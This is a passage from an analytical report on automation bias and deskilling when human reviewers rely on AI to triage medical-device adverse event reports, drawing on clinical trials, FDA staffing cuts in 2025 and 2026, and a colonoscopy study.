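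The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive recommendations without deliberate errors and another 22 to receive recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians, unaware of which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

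The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. These means differ by 11.6 percentage points, but the reported gap is 14.0 (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other influences on the scores. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with only 22 people in each, one group can easily end up a little stronger. The adjustment widened the gap by 2.4 points, which implies that the physicians with flawed advice would have scored slightly higher than the others if both groups had received the same advice. The adjustment also widened the gap in scores for the leading diagnosis (90.5% versus 76.1%), from 14.4 points to 18.3.

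Both figures understate the effect of a planted error because they average over cases with and without one. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the physicians with flawed advice must have scored about 62% on the other three, a raw drop of 23 points. According to the journal digest NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of these physicians probably never saw the errors. The drop was probably larger among those who did.

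Still, a score of 62% means the physicians often reached a good diagnosis despite the wrong advice. The course may have helped, but everyone in the trial had taken it, so the results can't show how much. A later trial of 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a further safeguard.

The main score depends heavily on the leading diagnosis. In the version on MedPath, the best answer earns 18 points, while a correct supporting finding or next step earns one. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the best answer only two points. A physician who accepted ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis but listed sensible tests would lose much more under the later scheme. The heavier weighting is defensible because a wrong diagnosis matters most to the patient, but it means the size of the gap depends partly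 on the scoring.

### Wrong advice from a machine or from anyone

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, object that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT might also have accepted it from a colleague's referral letter. The Pakistani trial can't rule this out, because both groups received ChatGPT advice that differed only in its errors.

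To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a group that received identically worded errors but believed that an experienced colleague had written them. A group with no advice would provide a baseline. Suppose physicians scored 80% alone, 66% with the colleague's wrong advice and 60% with ChatGPT's. Wrong advice in general would account for 14 of the 20 points lost, and the belief that it came from a machine would account for the other six.

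An experiment with chest X-rays came close to this design. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told the physicians that some of it came from an AI system. Inaccurate advice significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy whether the physicians thought it came from a human or from AI. Radiologists rated advice as worse when they believed it came from AI, but physicians with less expertise in the task did not.

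This is a good objection, but it changes what the trial shows more than what a regulator should worry about. If a wrong "routine" label leads a reviewer to overlook the patient without a pulse, the report has been missed, whether or not a human's label would have had the same effect. However, the alternative to a model's label is often one chosen by a person, such as the manufacturer's event type. If reviewers follow both equally, replacing a poor human label with a better one from a model would reduce misses, and training reviewers to distrust AI in particular would address only part of the problem.

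### The study of 223 physicians

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) consists of two experiments. The treatment worked in the first, which had 105 physicians, and was ineffective in the second, which had 118. The study has been reported as one in which 223 physicians trusted an AI system about an ineffective treatment, but that figure combines both experiments.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In reality, both groups recovered at the same rates. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

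| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery rate with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery rate without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| Treated, labelled highly sensitive | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, labelled lowly sensitive | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, labelled highly sensitive | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, labelled lowly sensitive | 51.0 | 47.2 |
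| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians rated the treatment almost exactly right for patients with the unfavourable label and overrated it for the others. They still withheld it from 44% of the patients with the unfavourable label. For a typical physician, this meant nearly seven fewer recoveries among those 30 patients than if all had received the treatment.

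In the second experiment, the physicians believed that an ineffective treatment worked, and their own choices made the mistake hard to discover. A typical physician treated about 23 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and saw about 16 of them recover, but had only about seven untreated patients with the same label for comparison. Errors in a "routine" label could be similarly hard to discover, because reviewers who skim the reports that carry it find few problems in them, and the label then seems reliable.

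Neither experiment included patients without labels, so the results can't show how much of the error the AI caused. People tend to overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and Vinas and colleagues chose the high recovery rate for that reason. They had found the same pattern in internet volunteers using a classification they did not describe as AI-based, which supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection.

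Vinas and colleagues acknowledge another explanation. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, so some deference was sensible. They were also anonymous participants from an online survey platform who described themselves as doctors. A device reviewer usually knows more about infusion pumps than these physicians could have known about an invented disease.

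Two other studies also had 223 participants and are easy to confuse with this research. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested physicians and nurses, who judged from photographs whether the skin around a wound had softened from moisture. Küper and colleagues surveyed dermatologists, who classified images of skin lesions. The study of 223 healthcare professionals that Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) mention in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* is the one on wounds, which involved no treatment.

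In the study by Liu and colleagues, correct AI advice multiplied the odds of an accurate decision by ten, which they describe as making one ten times as probable. If a clinician has an even chance of being right, multiplying the odds by ten raises the probability only from 50% to 91%. Kücking and colleagues found that correct recommendations helped and wrong ones hurt, so the AI's overall effect compared with the participants' own baseline was unclear. Participants who had done well without the AI, or who had longer experience, were more accurate. Stated trust in AI made no significant difference, and it did not predict the physicians' decisions in the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues either. Among Beck and colleagues' annotators, however, attitudes to AI were the best predictor of performance.

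### Results that point the other way

Clinicians do not always adopt a model's output. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on this report. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot on their own than for those who had not used it, and patients found communication easier.

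To look for automation bias, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from 876 of the specialists' notes whether the patient had used the chatbot. The classifier did no better than chance (F1 = 0.57, P = 0.81). They also found no significant difference between the two groups of patients in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment that the specialists recorded. They regard these results as compelling evidence that the physicians did not directly adopt the model's content.

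The result is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial made copying difficult. The researchers had the specialists read the report on the patient's phone to prevent them from pasting text into their notes. A device reviewer would probably see the model's summary on the same screen as the form.

The classifier also could not detect the kind of error that matters most in triage. If the chatbot's diagnosis were wrong in one case out of 50 and the specialist accepted it every time, the notes as a whole would still look ordinary, because a wrong diagnosis reads much like a right one. The trial had no planted errors, so nobody knows how specialists responded when the chatbot was wrong. They do seem to have used its ideas, since 63 of the 72 who found it useful for their decisions named the preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

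A smaller study accounted better for mistakes that physicians would have made anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family physicians talk to simulated patients in 260 consultations. An AI assistant showed the physician possible diagnoses in some consultations and ran in the background, with its output hidden, in the others.

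When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Physicians who could not see it gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, presumably because the case misled them too. The 17-point difference is the estimate of automation bias, and counting every match as automation bias would more than triple it. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

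Overall, the physicians did better with the assistant, including the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% of those without it. The comparison somewhat favours the assistant because the physicians were not allowed to look anything up. At least one author works for the company that makes the assistant.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the largest trial with a favourable result, the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings, which would include many that screening had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it).

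MASAI is the most encouraging clinical evidence for triage. The radiologists were doing their real job, and about one woman in 200 had a detected cancer under standard reading, the same frequency as urgent reports in the million-report example. Its result is compatible with that of Dratsch and colleagues, who showed what happens when the suggestion is wrong, because MASAI measured the total effect of a system that was usually right. But MASAI's advantage may not extend to language models and long narratives. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access must have ignored or overruled much correct advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

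### People who review safety reports

Drug safety reviewers at the FDA have also resisted some AI tools. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes how reviewers responded to two kinds of software, one that groups likely duplicate reports and one that rates the likelihood that a drug caused the event.

The reviewers accepted the tool for finding duplicates. They said it saved time and found some cases they would have missed, though they still had to check its matches. They were sceptical of the tool for judging causes, because they considered the task hard even for people. It explained too little and could not consider what they knew from outside the report. Their view of the difficulty was reasonable, since three experts who judged causes in an earlier FDA study all agreed on only 61% of the reports, even after the researchers reduced the five possible ratings to two.

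These reactions suggest that experienced reviewers do not automatically welcome a machine's judgement, but they do not show how the reviewers would treat a wrong label. Ball and colleagues collected opinions during development and pilots, mostly about software older than today's language models, and did not plant errors. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* showed that people's stated views of AI can be a poor guide to whether they follow it. Even the popular tool carries some risk in a device database, because a reviewer who wrongly accepts two reports of a stopped pump as duplicates removes one event from the count.

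Other research with safety reviewers has focused on usability. In user tests of a prototype for checking the quality of medication error reports, participants found highlighting and commenting more useful than sliders or suggestions of similar reports. Such findings can help designers fit tools to reviewers' work, but reviewers who find highlighting useful may still miss important text that is not highlighted.

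*Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026) describes the experiment closest to report review. Two pairs of reviewers, none of them dermatologists, learned to recognise skin reactions to cancer treatments that activate the immune system, then looked for them in clinical notes. One pair worked unassisted, while the other started from a language model's assessment and supporting evidence, which they could accept, change or check. The researchers compared both pairs' findings with a specialist's judgement, which the reviewers could not see.

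The task resembles device triage because people read medical narratives and decide whether a model has classified an adverse event correctly. But each group had only two people, so a difference in accuracy could easily come from differences between the individuals. The study's other primary outcome, agreement between the two reviewers in a pair, could rise simply because both saw the same assessment. Neither measure isolates how often reviewers accepted the model's mistakes. The MARCA study of drug reports has a similar gap, because Lopez and colleagues compared assisted assessments with an expert reference but did not compare separate groups of experts working with and without the system.

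No published experiment appears to have planted wrong model labels in drug or device reports and measured how professional reviewers responded, so direct evidence on automation bias in device report triage is missing. Agarwal and colleagues base their warning on experiments in other settings, and how well it applies here depends on how similar those settings are to a report queue.

### From the clinic to the report queue

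The experiments differ from report review in at least five ways that could affect a reviewer's tendency to accept a wrong "routine" label. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of each difference. These effects are inferences, since none of the clinical experiments above varied the five factors.

| | Clinical experiments | Device report queue | Likely effect in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
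| Wrong advice | 30% of suggestions in the main mammogram set, half of the cases in the Pakistani trial | 1 in 3,600 "routine" labels in the example | More acceptance |
| Base rate | Every written case had a diagnosis to find | 1 report in 200 is urgent in the example | More acceptance |
| Time per item | 12.5 minutes per case in the Pakistani trial | Five minutes in the example | Slightly more acceptance |
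| Feedback | After every patient in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* | Rare, and often months late | More acceptance |
| Accountability | No real patients at risk | Real patients and a lasting record | Less acceptance, with exceptions |

In practice, reviewers would probably accept a given wrong "routine" label more readily than they did in the experiments, but they would encounter such labels far less often.

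The error rate is the largest difference. Physicians who meet three errors in six cases may well become suspicious, but a reviewer could read reports labelled routine for nearly two months before seeing a wrong label. Even if the reviewer noticed it, one mistake in that time would hardly seem reason to stop trusting routine labels. False alarms are much more common, but they would mainly teach the reviewer to distrust flags.

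Researchers can't easily test reviewers at the error rate found in daily work. Collecting responses to 100 wrong "routine" labels at that rate would take 360,000 reports and 30,000 hours of reading. An affordable experiment has to plant more errors, which may put participants on their guard. If it does, the experiment will probably underestimate how often reviewers miss errors in daily work.

The low base rate of serious reports also makes a wrong "routine" label harder to catch. The Pakistani physicians knew that every patient had something to diagnose, but device reviewers correctly expect most reports to be routine, so a dull first paragraph and a "routine" label reinforce each other. In MASAI, AI support improved detection even though cancer was rare, which is a reason not to exaggerate this problem. However, radiologists expect to find cancers they can recognise, whereas a device report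 may describe a fault that nobody has seen before.

Time probably matters less than it seems to. Five minutes is enough to read most device reports to the end, and Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time annotators spent and their accuracy. The risk comes from long entries with several follow-ups, which take more than five minutes, and from targets that reward reviewers for finishing sooner. In the Chinese trial, specialists spent 15 seconds on the chatbot's report just before meeting the patient, who could correct it, whereas device reviewers have to read the narrative to find errors in its summary.

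Report reviewers get little feedback because a wrongly closed report usually prompts no further questions to the manufacturer. If the FDA recalls the device a year later, people may not connect the recall to the reviewer's decision. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* had immediate feedback on every patient and still failed to see that the labels were meaningless. Reviewers who never learn the outcome have even less chance of discovering the model's weaknesses, and more feedback would not be enough if they kept looking for problems mainly where the labels directed them.

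Accountability is the main reason to expect less automation bias from professionals. Dratsch, quoted by RSNA, thinks that people who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to it. Unlike an anonymous survey participant, a regulator's employee knows that a real patient may depend on the next report. But if reviewers have to explain why they overruled the model and never why they agreed with it, accountability could make them less likely to reject a wrong label.

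## How savings and staff cuts change the reviewer's job

The clinical experiments gave each participant a fixed set of cases. In a safety office, the time available for each report depends on how many reviewers there are, and a model that sorts reports well gives managers a reason to employ fewer. Agarwal and colleagues feared that organisations would cut expert staff for this reason. A smaller staff could then make the model look better than it is:

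1. The office loses reviewers.
2. Those who remain have less time for each report.
3. They check the model's labels less thoroughly.
4. They find fewer of its mistakes.
5. The model seems to perform better, because fewer mistakes come to light.
6. Managers conclude that they need fewer reviewers, and cut again.

A hiring freeze or a rise in the number of reports could start the same sequence, even if AI didn't cause the first loss of staff.

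### What half the staff can check

Reading three million reports at five minutes each takes 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 139 people at 1,800 hours each. If the office halves that staff and the remaining reviewers still open every report, they have two and a half minutes for each.

That is enough time to read most narratives. The average report is fewer than 300 words long and takes just over a minute to read. But reading takes just as long after staff cuts, so reviewers have less time for everything else, such as looking at the event log or searching for similar reports. The time left for this drops from nearly four minutes per report to less than one and a half.

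Growth in the number of reports has the same effect as a staff cut. The FDA's device records grew by about 13% a year between 2015 and 2025. At that rate the number doubles in just under six years, and an office that kept all its staff would still end up with two and a half minutes per report.

The next table applies the model from the million-report example to three million reports, of which 15,000 are urgent. The model flags 14,250 of the urgent reports and labels the other 750 routine. With five minutes per report, reviewers miss 2% of the flagged urgent reports and 50% of the urgent reports labelled routine, as before. The miss rates in the lower rows are also invented, on the assumption that hurried reviewers save time mainly on reports labelled routine.

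| Reviewers | Minutes per report | Flagged urgent reports caught | Model's 750 misses caught | Model's apparent sensitivity | Urgent reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 139 | 5 | 13,965 (98%) | 375 (50%) | 97.4% | 660 |
| 69 | 2.5 | 13,680 (96%) | 150 (20%) | 98.9% | 1,170 |
| 35 | 1.25 | 13,395 (94%) | 30 (4%) | 99.8% | 1,575 |

The model's true sensitivity is 95% in every row. The apparent figure is what the office would calculate if it counted only the urgent reports that its reviewers recognised. With true sensitivity s, and miss rates f for flagged urgent reports and r for those labelled routine,

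apparent sensitivity = s(1 − f) ÷ [s(1 − f) + (1 − s)(1 − r)].

As r approaches 1, the apparent sensitivity approaches 100%, no matter how bad the model is. In the example, it rises from 97.4% to 99.8% while the number of missed urgent reports more than doubles.

The table also gives a reason to use the model. Without it, the full staff would miss 10% of the urgent reports, or 1,500. With it, half the staff would miss 1,170, so a manager could truthfully claim that the office cost less and missed fewer urgent reports. But reviewers would find only a fifth of the model's mistakes, and those mistakes might all concern the same new fault.

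### Which steps have evidence

If the number of reports and the way of working stay the same, cutting staff proportionally reduces the time available for each report. A tool that saves time on other tasks, such as filling in forms, can make up for some of the lost staff.

The evidence that people with less time check less is mixed. Alberdi and colleagues argue that time pressure can cause misses, and the mammogram readers who overlooked more cancers after a wrong AI result also searched for less time. But in Beck and colleagues' experiment, the time annotators spent barely correlated with their accuracy. None of these researchers reduced a team's size and then measured what its members stopped doing.

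If reviewers check less, they will almost certainly find fewer errors and so improve a score based on those errors. Carefully reading a random sample of unflagged reports would give a more accurate figure.

The claim that a triage model's good score leads to further staff cuts has the least evidence. No regulator appears to have dismissed reviewers because a model performed well, but FDA Law Blog used similar reasoning when it argued that malfunction reports could not be essential because analysts had read so few of them.

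### Who lost their jobs in 2025

CDRH's recent history shows how a regulator copes with a sudden loss of staff. The first dismissals, in mid-February 2025, targeted probationary workers, most of whom had been at the FDA for less than two years. More than 1,000 FDA employees lost their jobs, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists with a news service. Fees from device companies paid at least part of the salaries of 180 or more of them.

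Many of these people reviewed devices. Scott Whitaker, head of the device industry trade group AdvaMed, told BioPharma Dive that the dismissals removed the newest employees, who had specialised skills "particularly in the digital and AI space". They would presumably have been good at spotting a model's mistakes.

Within days, the FDA reversed many of the dismissals, calling back staff who worked on AI, diabetes, heart, neurological and breathing devices, MedTech Dive reported. Fortune (2025) noted that the reversal followed lobbying by the device industry, which pays the agency hundreds of millions of dollars a year to fund extra scientists and prompt product reviews.

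On 1 April the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, laid off another 3,500 FDA employees. About 200 of them worked at CDRH, according to Citeline's *CDRH Staff Cuts Focus On Administrative Workers, Spare Reviewers*. HHS had promised to keep device reviewers and inspectors, and it mostly cut people in management, communications, training and public records.

Two of these losses affected adverse event reports directly. An employee told MedTech Dive that HHS had removed leaders across the Office of Regulatory Programs, which runs the adverse event reporting and recall programmes. Some of the office's staff later returned. HHS also dismissed people who handled requests for public records. Madris Kinard of Device Events, a former FDA analyst, warned that without them the FDA couldn't release its monthly safety data, because someone has to remove the names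 of doctors and hospitals first. RAPS (2025) reported that the records staff's work had largely stopped and that by May the FDA was calling them back.

Many others left by choice or retired early. The FDA lost about 21% of its workforce, or more than 4,400 people, between September 2024 and January 2026, according to data from the government's personnel office. The data have no separate figure for CDRH, and HHS did not provide one when MedTech Dive asked several times. In August 2025, ProPublica estimated that the center had lost about 22% of its staff, which would be about 500 of the 2,260 people it employed in 2024.

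Nobody outside the FDA seems to know how many of the 500 read adverse event reports. A 22% cut to the 139 reviewers in the example would leave 108, with 3.9 minutes for each report instead of five.

The FDA's drug center also had a net loss of 1,093 employees in the 2025 fiscal year, and its biologics center had a net loss of 224 (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). Both had grown the year before.

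There is no good evidence that AI caused the staff cuts. The FDA announced Elsa in June, after both rounds of dismissals. A month later, the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) wrote that it remained to be seen whether the tool would ease the agency's workload. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, defended the April layoffs by saying that HHS's budget had grown by 38% in four years and that its existing approach wasn't working. Steven Grossman, a consultant who follows the agency, called the cuts "rapid, arbitrary" and said they weren't based on any analysis of how the FDA could succeed with fewer people.

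A shortage of staff could easily make AI more attractive, too. CDRH's 2025 annual report describes Elsa as a tool to "help staff streamline routine tasks". Someone who has taken on a departed colleague's work has an obvious reason to use it and less time to check its output.

### What short-staffed officials leave undone

In December 2025 GAO reported on FDA's oversight of recalls, which CDRH shares with the agency's inspection office. Officials in that office said they often lacked the staff to read the status reports that manufacturers send during a recall. They also often skipped the visits that confirm whether hospitals and others have received the recall notice and acted on it.

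They put the most dangerous recalls first, and the early stages of a recall before the late ones. These priorities are sensible, but they delay the final stage. The FDA aims to close a recall within three months of the manufacturer's request, after confirming that the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device. It missed that goal for 74% of recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. For the most dangerous class, this stage took an average of 263 business days, or about a year.

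The inspection office had started hiring three more people for recalls and had contracted for a fourth, but the federal hiring freeze of early 2025 stopped the hiring, and the FDA cancelled the contract. The agency had workforce plans for 2023 to 2027, but officials told GAO that they now considered these plans obsolete and hadn't reassessed how many people they needed. HHS accepted GAO's recommendation to do so.

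These findings are the best available support for the claim that understaffed officials check less, but they have limits. GAO didn't measure how thoroughly anyone reads adverse event reports, which are different documents from recall status reports. Its recall data end in September 2024, so the 2025 cuts can't have caused the missed goals. Peter Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner, told ProPublica that he would worry that things are now even worse than GAO found. That is plausible, but Lurie left the agency in 2017.

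The officials also complained about databases that require a lot of manual data entry. Automating that work would give them time for the checks they skip, without relying on a model to pick out the reports that matter.

### Why the output figures held up

After the February dismissals, lawyers told RAPS they expected the FDA to miss the review targets it had agreed with the device industry. CDRH has so far reported no missed targets. "It has not been easy to accomplish these goals with fewer hands to help," its director, Michelle Tarver, told a conference in October 2025 (quoted in Al-Faruque, 2025, *Tarver*). Whitaker said AdvaMed had not yet seen the center fall behind, though the group lacked up-to-date information on all pending applications.

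| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Device submissions received | 20,727 | 21,780 |
| Novel devices authorised | 120 | 124 |
| Guidance documents issued | 38 | 21 |

These figures come from MedTech Dive. If CDRH did lose 22% of its staff, it received about a third more submissions per remaining employee than in 2024. The center also sent 59 warning letters and published 110 recall communications in 2025, more than the year before.

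One explanation is that the center had become more efficient or had some slack. Its staff may have dropped work of little value, and Elsa may have saved them time. An office that does the same work with fewer people isn't necessarily doing it badly.

Another possibility is that staff moved their effort to tasks with deadlines. The people who review new devices also do postmarket work, such as helping to classify recalls and tracking adverse events. Almost any reviewer with an application due on Friday and 300 unread malfunction reports with no due date would finish the application first.

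The center's published targets wouldn't show such a shift. All nine targets in the FDA's *CDRH Annual Report 2025* concern how quickly staff handle applications and requests for advice before a device reaches the market. The document has no count of the adverse event reports that anyone read. Tarver writes in it that some numbers look different from past years because of choices about priorities.

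The increase in warning letters and recall communications is evidence against this explanation, because both are postmarket work. But they mostly concern problems that somebody has already found. CDRH also extended its early alerts about potentially dangerous recalls to all device types in 2025, which may account for part of the increase in communications.

There are some signs of hurried work. Lawyers told MedTech Dive that companies were getting less detailed explanations of what was wrong with their applications, and that new reviewers sometimes reversed their predecessors' positions. The lawyers represent device companies, and their complaints concern applications, not adverse event reports. Hurried review of those reports would probably draw fewer complaints, because patients have no way of knowing if a reviewer spent only thirty seconds on theirs.

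### Hiring again in 2026

After cutting staff, the FDA began to hire rather than make further cuts. In March 2026 HHS said the agency was recruiting more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators, although the government's jobs site listed only 13 FDA posts on March 25. By the end of June, officials were talking of hiring or rehiring more than 2,000 people, according to *FDA to Hire 2,200 Staffers as it Narrows Search for Commissioner* (Henderson, 2026).

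Reuter (2026) reports in *Medtech leaders discuss AI, cybersecurity and M&A at AdvaMed's The MedTech Conference* that CDRH's leaders gave an update on hiring in October, after what the outlet called significant staff losses. Tarver said the center was on a "recruiting tear", according to RAPS's *Tarver*.

The FDA was still short of staff in November, with more than 1,000 open jobs. A lawyer interviewed in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) thought its staffing problems were unlikely to end soon. New device reviewers also need two to three years of training. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that some employees feared a new HHS performance assessment would lead to more layoffs.

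The rehiring is evidence against any claim that the loop is inevitable. Leaders noticed the staff shortage even though the center's main performance figures looked fine. But they may have noticed it because companies with pending applications did. A company waiting for approval of a heart valve knows when its reviewer has left, and it helps to pay for the replacement. No group of comparable influence is waiting for someone to read a report about a pump that stopped. CDRH's hiring might therefore restore its capacity to review applications long before its capacity to read reports, and public figures don't show where the new staff will work.

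### Where the AEMS savings come from

AEMS, the FDA's new reporting system, is the clearest example of a budget argument for modernising how adverse event reports are handled. The seven databases it replaces cost about $37 million a year to run, or $185 million over five years. The FDA expects to save about $120 million of that, nearly two thirds, so AEMS would cost about $13 million a year to run.

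The FDA attributes the $120 million in savings to the efficiencies of a single system. Its announcement doesn't mention dismissing reviewers or having a model read reports in their place, so it doesn't support citing the figure as money saved by replacing experts with AI. It doesn't break down the figure, and some of the money may have paid people who maintained the old databases. The estimate predates the delay in moving device reports to AEMS, and each extra month of running MAUDE probably reduces the savings a little.

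Public records work is the one area where automation and job losses clearly overlap. HHS dismissed records staff in April 2025, and AEMS, launched eleven months later, includes an AI tool for redaction. The FDA also expects fewer records requests because the new system publishes reports in real time. This overlap doesn't establish a plan to replace people with software, since the FDA had called some of the staff back long before AEMS existed and no public document connects the dismissals with the decision to automate.

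The savings of $24 million a year could pay for more human review. They would cover all 139 reviewers in the example if each cost about $173,000 a year, including overheads. The FDA lists less administrative work for its staff among the aims of AEMS, but it hasn't committed the money or time saved to reading reports.

### Manufacturers and their contractors

Manufacturers file nearly all device reports, and they have to sort customer complaints before the FDA sees anything. A poor decision at this stage can do more damage than one by the regulator. ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* found that Philips Respironics had received thousands of complaints about its breathing machines but didn't pass them on to the FDA before recalling the machines in 2021. The FDA had also received hundreds of complaints directly over many years. Foam inside the machines could break down and release toxic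 material into patients' lungs. Philips maintains that the foam caused "no appreciable harm".

The Philips case, which didn't involve language models, shows that a regulator can't rely on its own careful reviewers to make up for weak ones at a company, because the regulator's staff can read only what the company sends.

Companies have reason to economise on reading complaints, because the work earns no revenue and the number of complaints tends to grow with sales. Reuter reports that medtech executives at the October 2026 conference expected companies with limited resources to trim their product ranges. This is evidence of general cost pressure, not of cuts to safety departments.

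Very little public evidence shows how automation has affected headcount in those departments. The drug company that drafted case letters with ChatGPT saved significant time, but that doesn't show whether anyone lost a job. Suppliers of such tools and the contractors who process cases have a commercial interest in reporting large savings, and companies rarely publish the size of their safety teams. The evidence is far too limited to show either that AI has already made deep cuts to these teams or that it has freed their experts for harder cases.

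A hypothetical contractor has 12 employees who each process ten cases a day. A tool that fills in forms cuts the time per case by a third, so each person can now process 15. The contractor can handle the same 120 cases with eight people and lower its price, or it can keep all 12 and use four people's time to check the serious cases again. A contractor paid a fixed price per case has a strong incentive to cut staff unless its client asks for the second check and pays for it.

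### The argument for automating anyway

Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, says in *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that there would never be enough people or time for humans alone to analyse all the available information. He considers letting AI make a first attempt at recognising safety signals a valuable next step, but cautions that moving too fast could create more problems than it solves.

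"Impossible" is too strong a word for having people review every report, if that means a single quick reading. Giving every device report five minutes would take 139 people, about 6% of CDRH's staff in 2024. At the same rate, the six million reports that the FDA receives each year on all products would take about 278 people. That is a lot of people for an agency that is short of staff, but a government could pay for them if it wanted to.

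Pitts's argument is stronger if "analyse" means more than reading. Spending 30 minutes on each of three million device reports, enough to compare it with earlier ones and check the details, would require 833 people, or more than a third of CDRH's 2024 staff. They would spend most of that time on reports that turned out to be routine. CDRH couldn't review all its reports consistently even in 2006, so without automation many would probably still get little or no attention.

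The case for automation is strongest when an office keeps its staff. In the example, the model flags 300,000 of the three million reports. If all 139 reviewers stayed, they could spend 20 minutes on each flagged report, which would take 100,000 hours. They would still have 150,000 hours for the other 2.7 million, or more than three minutes each. If half the staff spent 20 minutes on each flagged report, they would have only 25,000 hours left for the rest, or about 33 seconds each, which isn't enough to read the average narrative.

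## How reviewers lose skill and models lose independent correction

Keeping all 139 reviewers would not by itself preserve their skills. *Deskilling* is the loss of a person's unaided ability after relying on a machine. Experienced reviewers could lose their sense of what an ordinary report looks like, and new ones might never acquire it. Labels that reviewers accept without checking can also become the data for testing or retraining the model, which makes its errors harder to find. Both effects are slow and would not be obvious in a month's figures.

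### What routine reports teach

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each report can read 96 in an eight-hour day. In the million-report example, a reviewer reading from the whole queue finds an urgent report about every two days, among roughly 200 routine ones. A reviewer reading only the flagged pile finds four or five a day, and the model scored even the routine reports in that pile as alarming.

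The first reviewer sees many routine complaints about pump displays and might notice that this month's also mention a bag that emptied early. The second reviewer has little to compare those complaints with. Software can detect a rise in display complaints by counting codes, but only if the reports are coded correctly.

Reviewers could plausibly lose skill by relying on AI, but nobody seems to have measured this in people who review safety reports. The best evidence on deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

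### Unaided detection at four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Once introduced, it switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced the AI tool. They excluded each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

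| | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and concentrated less without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

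The last row of the table complicates this explanation. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If adding the tool had been the only change, the rate with AI on should have been about 36.5%, but it was lower than before the clinics had the tool. The doctors' own search may have deteriorated so much that the tool couldn't make up for it, or something else may have lowered detection on all days.

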